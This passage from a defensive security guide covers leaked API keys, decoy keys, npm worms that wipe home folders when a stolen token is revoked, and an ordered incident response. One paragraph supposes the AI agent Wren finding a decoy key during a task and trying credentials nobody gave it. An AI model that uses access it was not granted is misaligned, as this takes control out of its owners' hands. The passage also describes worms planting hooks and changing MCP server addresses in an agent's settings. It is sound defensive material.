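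In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, Cabra describes an experiment by Entro, which sells software for managing such credentials. Entro's researchers published working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. On average, someone first tried to use a key after 17 minutes, and the fastest attempt came after nine minutes.

The attackers first looked at what the account was worth. One requested its spending figures, and another checked which AI models it could use. They then tried hundreds of times to run models, but every attempt failed because Entro had restricted the keys' permissions.

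Cabra doesn't report how many keys Entro planted, so the 17-minute average is only a rough guide. But it is consistent with results from the CyberDesserts decoy server, where attackers tested most keys in under 90 seconds. Google Cloud writes in its rotation advice that thieves might take days or weeks to discover a leaked key, which now seems too optimistic for keys on popular public sites. A key that an infostealer copies from a laptop may take longer to reach someone who uses it, because criminals often sort and sell the stolen data first.

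Publicly leaked keys are best revoked automatically. GitHub searches public repositories for Claude API keys and reports them to Anthropic, which deactivates them and emails the owner. Any program that relied on a deactivated key immediately stops working, so the company still needs its list of what uses each key. This scanning doesn't cover keys stolen from a private machine.

### Decoy keys

A decoy key, or honeytoken, looks like a real credential but gives access to nothing valuable and alerts its owner when someone tries to use it. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea. Juels and Rivest later applied it to password databases by storing false entries beside the real ones. Canarytokens, a standalone service, now generates decoy web addresses, documents and domain names.

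Suppose the payments company creates a cloud key with no permissions and puts it in a declaration for an MCP server that Wren has switched off. No legitimate program needs this key, so anyone who tries it has probably copied the configuration, and the company should revoke the real secrets stored on the same machine. If each laptop and repository has a different decoy key, the company can tell where the theft happened.

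In the exposure calculation, a decoy can reduce D, the time until the company detects the theft and revokes the key. But it triggers an alert only when somebody tries it, which could be weeks after the theft if the log hasn't been sold yet. A thief who wants only the session tokens may never try the decoy.

Thieves may also recognise decoys. According to *PHANTOM*, earlier systems generate decoys statically, and no earlier work had tested them against modern automated scanners. Cabra noticed that the attackers in Entro's experiment skipped the usual request for checking an AWS key, probably because defenders watch for it. The alarm should therefore cover any use of the decoy, not just that request.

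Agents can cause false alarms. If Wren reads the decoy while looking for a way to complete a task, it might try the key itself. The company would still want to know that Wren uses credentials nobody told it to use.

### Replacing keys on an infected laptop

Suppose Wren's developer installs an npm package that contains a worm. The worm copies the ticket key and adds a hook to Wren's settings. An hour later the developer reads about the package, uninstalls it, and replaces the ticket key on the same laptop.

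Replacing the key would take the developer an afternoon, but the next time Wren started, the hook would run the malware again and the attacker would get the new key. If the worm had changed the ticket server's address instead, Wren would send the new key to the attacker without any malware running.

Anthropic advises revoking a key immediately if its owner suspects a compromise. GitHub also rotates or revokes exposed secrets first whenever it can. Rubín advises doing this from a clean device after an infostealer infection. Using a clean device need not delay revocation much, because the developer can borrow a colleague's computer and revoke the key within minutes. The replacement key should stay off the infected laptop until someone has rebuilt it.

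### Worms that react to revocation

Several worms in 2026 made it dangerous to revoke a stolen GitHub token immediately. They left a small program on the victim's machine that regularly tested the token and took action when the token stopped working.

| Worm | Date | Trigger | Action |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | Late 2025 | The worm can neither spread nor send data out | Tries to delete the user's home folder |
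| Mini Shai-Hulud | May 2026 | Stolen token stops working | Deletes the home folder |
| Miasma | June 2026 | Stolen token stops working | Deletes the home folder |
| keyv and cacheable worm | August 2026 | Stolen token stops working | Runs a command the attacker chooses |
| Tensorlake worm | October 2026 | Stolen token stops working | Deletes the home folder |

The evidence is strongest for Mini Shai-Hulud. Walton found the deletion command in the worm's published source code, and Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes an incident at the company where revoking the token immediately would have erased a developer's home folder. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports the same mechanism in Miasma. The evidence for the Tensorlake package is two news reports, Cross's *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (2026) and Antipov's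 *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* (2026).

The August worm spread through keyv and cacheable, two families of JavaScript packages that many other packages depend on. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) explains that the worm's monitoring program tested the token every 60 seconds and removed itself after 24 hours. The attacker could change the program's command remotely, so nobody could know in advance what revoking the token would trigger.

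Marinho's solution is to disconnect the machine from the network first. The monitoring program acts only when GitHub rejects the token, and a disconnected machine receives no reply from GitHub. Disconnecting also stops the malware from sending out more data.

That reasoning doesn't apply to every worm. According to Datadog Security Labs, Shai-Hulud 2.0 tried to delete the home folder if it could neither copy itself nor send out the data it had collected. Disconnecting a machine while the worm was still running might have triggered the deletion. Recent backups stored elsewhere are the only protection that works against both designs.

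### The order of response

For a machine that may have run one of these worms, Marinho recommends five steps in a fixed order:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on, because its memory contains evidence.
2. Copy the evidence, including the monitoring program's own record of when it started. Don't run anything found there.
3. Remove the monitoring program, the malware, and the hooks it added to agents and editors. If malicious code definitely ran, rebuild the machine instead.
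4. Revoke and replace the secrets, starting with the npm token to stop the worm from spreading.
5. Check what the thief did with them.

The weak point of this order is the delay before step 4, because the thief already has the secrets and can use them from another computer while the company collects evidence. With Miasma, the delay also helps other attackers. SafeDep found that the worm includes victims' tokens in its uploads, where later copies of the worm can find them.

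The company could shorten the delay by revoking the secrets from a clean device right after step 1, provided that every machine on which the worm stole that token is offline and stays offline until someone has cleaned it. The August worm's monitoring program needs a reply from GitHub, so it can't react to a revocation while its machine is offline. Revoking this early is realistic for one laptop, but Marinho's order is safer when the same token is also on build machines that nobody has checked yet.

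The known monitoring programs test only a GitHub token, so revoking a cloud key or the ticket key probably wouldn't trigger them. But an attacker could easily make them test other keys, and disconnecting a laptop first takes only a minute. If a key has leaked through a public repository and no machine is infected, the owner should revoke it at once.

Rebuilding the laptop removes the malware, but the developer may bring it back by restoring old files. Like Miasma, the August worm put hooks into source repositories, and Marinho warns that a security engineer who copies and opens one to investigate could infect their computer. Before giving Wren the new keys, the company should compare Wren's hooks, MCP declarations, approval settings and server addresses with a version from before the infection.

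In step 5, the company looks for packages and repositories that nobody on the team published, and for unexpected use of its cloud accounts. It should also look for new keys, because a thief who used the stolen cloud key to create another one still has access after the company revokes the first. GitHub advises keeping any repository that leaked a secret, because deleting it also deletes the history that investigators need.
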